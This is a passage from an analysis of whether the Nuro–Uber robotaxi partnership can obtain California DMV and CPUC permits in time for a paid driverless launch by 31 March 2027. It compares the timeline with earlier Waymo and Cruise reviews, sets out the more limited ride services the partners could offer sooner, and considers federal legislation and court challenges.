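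Nuro also needs to log miles in the same weather and at the same hours that Uber wants to sell rides. December has long nights and rain, so it is a good month to log some of them, as long as the rain is no heavier than the cars' permit allows.

### How quickly the CPUC could decide

Waymo's first application for paid driverless service took 241 days. To finish by 31 March 2027, a review of that length would have had to begin by 2 August 2026, almost four months before the partners announced their first driverless tests. Cruise's first application took 209 days, and a review that short would have had to begin by 3 September.

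Cruise's later request to expand its paid service also went to a vote of the CPUC's commissioners and took 237 days, so the other two cases were not unusually slow.

Waymo waited longer partly because of a longer comment period and a postponed vote, which Nuro might avoid. Without them, Waymo's review would have taken 151 days, with 20 for responses, 101 for staff to write the draft, and 30 for public review. That is the most useful estimate for an uncomplicated first application. For a decision by 31 March 2027, a review of that length would have had to begin by 31 October 2026, when the DMV had apparently not approved the Gravity.

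Even if Nuro had everything ready to file on 15 December, the CPUC would have only 106 days before the quarter ended. Responses would be due on 4 January, unless staff extended the deadline for the holidays, as they did when Waymo applied in December 2022. Staff would then have 56 days to publish a draft by 1 March, a step that took 101 days for Waymo. The commissioners would also need a meeting scheduled for the last day or so of March.

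Nuro's review could be shorter than Waymo's because the CPUC has already settled what a Passenger Safety Plan must contain and how to answer general objections to robotaxis, and a state appeal court has upheld Waymo's permit. Nuro's planned area may also help, since the CPUC (2025) received no protests when Waymo asked to expand to San José and more of the Peninsula.

But fewer protests would shorten the process only partly. Staff would still have to examine a new company's plan, write a resolution and wait for public comments. Waymo's San José request, by contrast, did not need a vote.

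Unlike Waymo's, Nuro's application would also raise questions about Uber's role and who owns the cars. The CPUC is considering such partnerships in its current rulemaking, so an opponent could argue that the application should wait for new rules. Staff would have to answer that argument, though they might well reject it because an application for one permit is different from a general policy question.

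The commissioners apparently adopted a first set of revisions to the rules in December 2026, so Nuro could be one of the first companies to apply under them. Regulators often request corrections when forms and requirements are new.

The CPUC spent 198 days reviewing Waymo's latest expansion, although the commissioners did not have to vote and staff already knew the company's operations. This is a reason not to rely too much on precedent. A review of that length would have had to begin by 14 September 2026 to finish in the first quarter of 2027. Waymo's request, however, covered much more of California than Nuro's probably would.

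On balance, a first decision in five months would be quick, and one in three and a half months would be exceptional.

### What could open by 31 March

The partners could lawfully offer the public several more limited ride services before they have every permit, but not the paid driverless service they have planned.

| Service | Permits needed for the Gravity | Could it open by 31 March 2027? | Would it meet the partners' plan? |
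|---|---|---|---|
| Paid driverless rides | DMV deployment permit and CPUC Driverless Deployment | Very unlikely | Yes |
| Paid rides with a safety driver | DMV deployment permit and CPUC Drivered Deployment | Possible, if the DMV decides early enough | No, because the cars would have a safety driver |
| Free driverless rides | DMV driverless testing permit and CPUC Driverless Pilot | Realistic | Only in part, because Uber could not charge |
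| Free rides with a safety driver | DMV drivered testing permit and CPUC Drivered Pilot | Yes, Nuro has both permits | No |

Accounts of the November announcement describe the plan slightly differently. GeekRadar writes of a "public launch", which could loosely include free driverless rides for ordinary Uber customers. Kothari writes that paid rides should start in the first quarter, and Faisal calls the plan a commercial launch. Free rides would not fit Kothari's or Faisal's description.

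The Driverless Pilot permit, which allows free driverless rides, is the quickest to get. Nuro can complete the required 30 days of driverless testing around 24 December, and CPUC staff can then approve the permit without a vote. Staff took 28 days to issue Nuro's Drivered Pilot permit, which came 15 days after Nuro (2026) wrote, on 22 April, that it was submitting its application for the pilot programme. At the same pace, Nuro could have the Driverless Pilot permit in January.

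The CPUC might take longer, because a driverless car requires more documents and staff have no deadline. Zoox waited about 19 months after applying for the registration exemption it needed, though its unusual vehicle may explain much of the wait. Even if Nuro's application took three times as long as its last one, the partners could still open a free service in March.

The partners may not want to offer free rides while they wait for permission to charge, because free rides earn nothing towards the cost of the cars, and according to Kothari even the ordinary Gravity starts at $81,750. If they did so for long, Nuro would have to renew its registration exemption for the pilot in about May 2027.

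A small free service would still make sense as a rehearsal. Faisal reported that Samarth Kejriwal, Uber's global head of autonomous mobility, said in November that the partners were preparing for "our first driverless passenger rides in the coming months". Employees will take those rides first. If the rides start in January or February, the partners will have only a few weeks to learn from them before the planned launch, whether or not the permits are ready.

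Paid rides with a safety driver depend mainly on the DMV. The CPUC's *AV Program Applications General Guidance* (2024) has a separate procedure for converting a Drivered Pilot permit into permission to charge, so Nuro would not need a commissioners' vote. If the DMV approved the Gravity in February, Uber might be able to collect fares in March, though Waymo waited five months between those two permits. Charging for these rides would mainly let the partners claim paying customers by their deadline.

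### Could Congress or a court remove the obstacle?

Federal law already bars states from setting vehicle safety standards that differ from a federal standard on the same aspect of performance. States still license drivers, register vehicles and regulate companies that carry passengers. California's robotaxi permits depend on this division of authority remaining in place.

Congress has considered changing how authority over self-driving vehicles is divided between the federal government and the states. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states from regulating the vehicles' design, construction or performance, but the Senate did not pass it. A House subcommittee took up a new bill with the same name in early 2026.

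A law like the 2017 bill could weaken the DMV's power to require test miles or a safety case, since both concern how well the car drives itself. It would threaten the CPUC's permits much less directly. The 2017 bill left registration, licensing, insurance and traffic rules to the states, and California could argue that a charter-party permit is a licence to carry passengers rather than a standard for the car.

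Federal legislation is very unlikely to help the partners by the end of March. Any bill that has not passed both houses by 3 January 2027 lapses when the new Congress begins. A new bill would have less than three months to pass both houses and get the president's signature. Even if it became law, California and the companies might go to court over which state permits it left in place.

The DMV's rules also face a legal challenge in California. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reported that the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had sued to repeal the rules behind the state's new truck permits. The DMV adopted those rules in April 2026 in the same package as its new requirements for cars. A ruling limited to trucks would not change Nuro's position, but if a court struck down the whole package, the DMV might return to its older rules,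 which required neither a minimum mileage nor a safety case.

That would remove a requirement Nuro can probably meet already, but it would not shorten the CPUC's review, which is the larger obstacle to a first-quarter launch.
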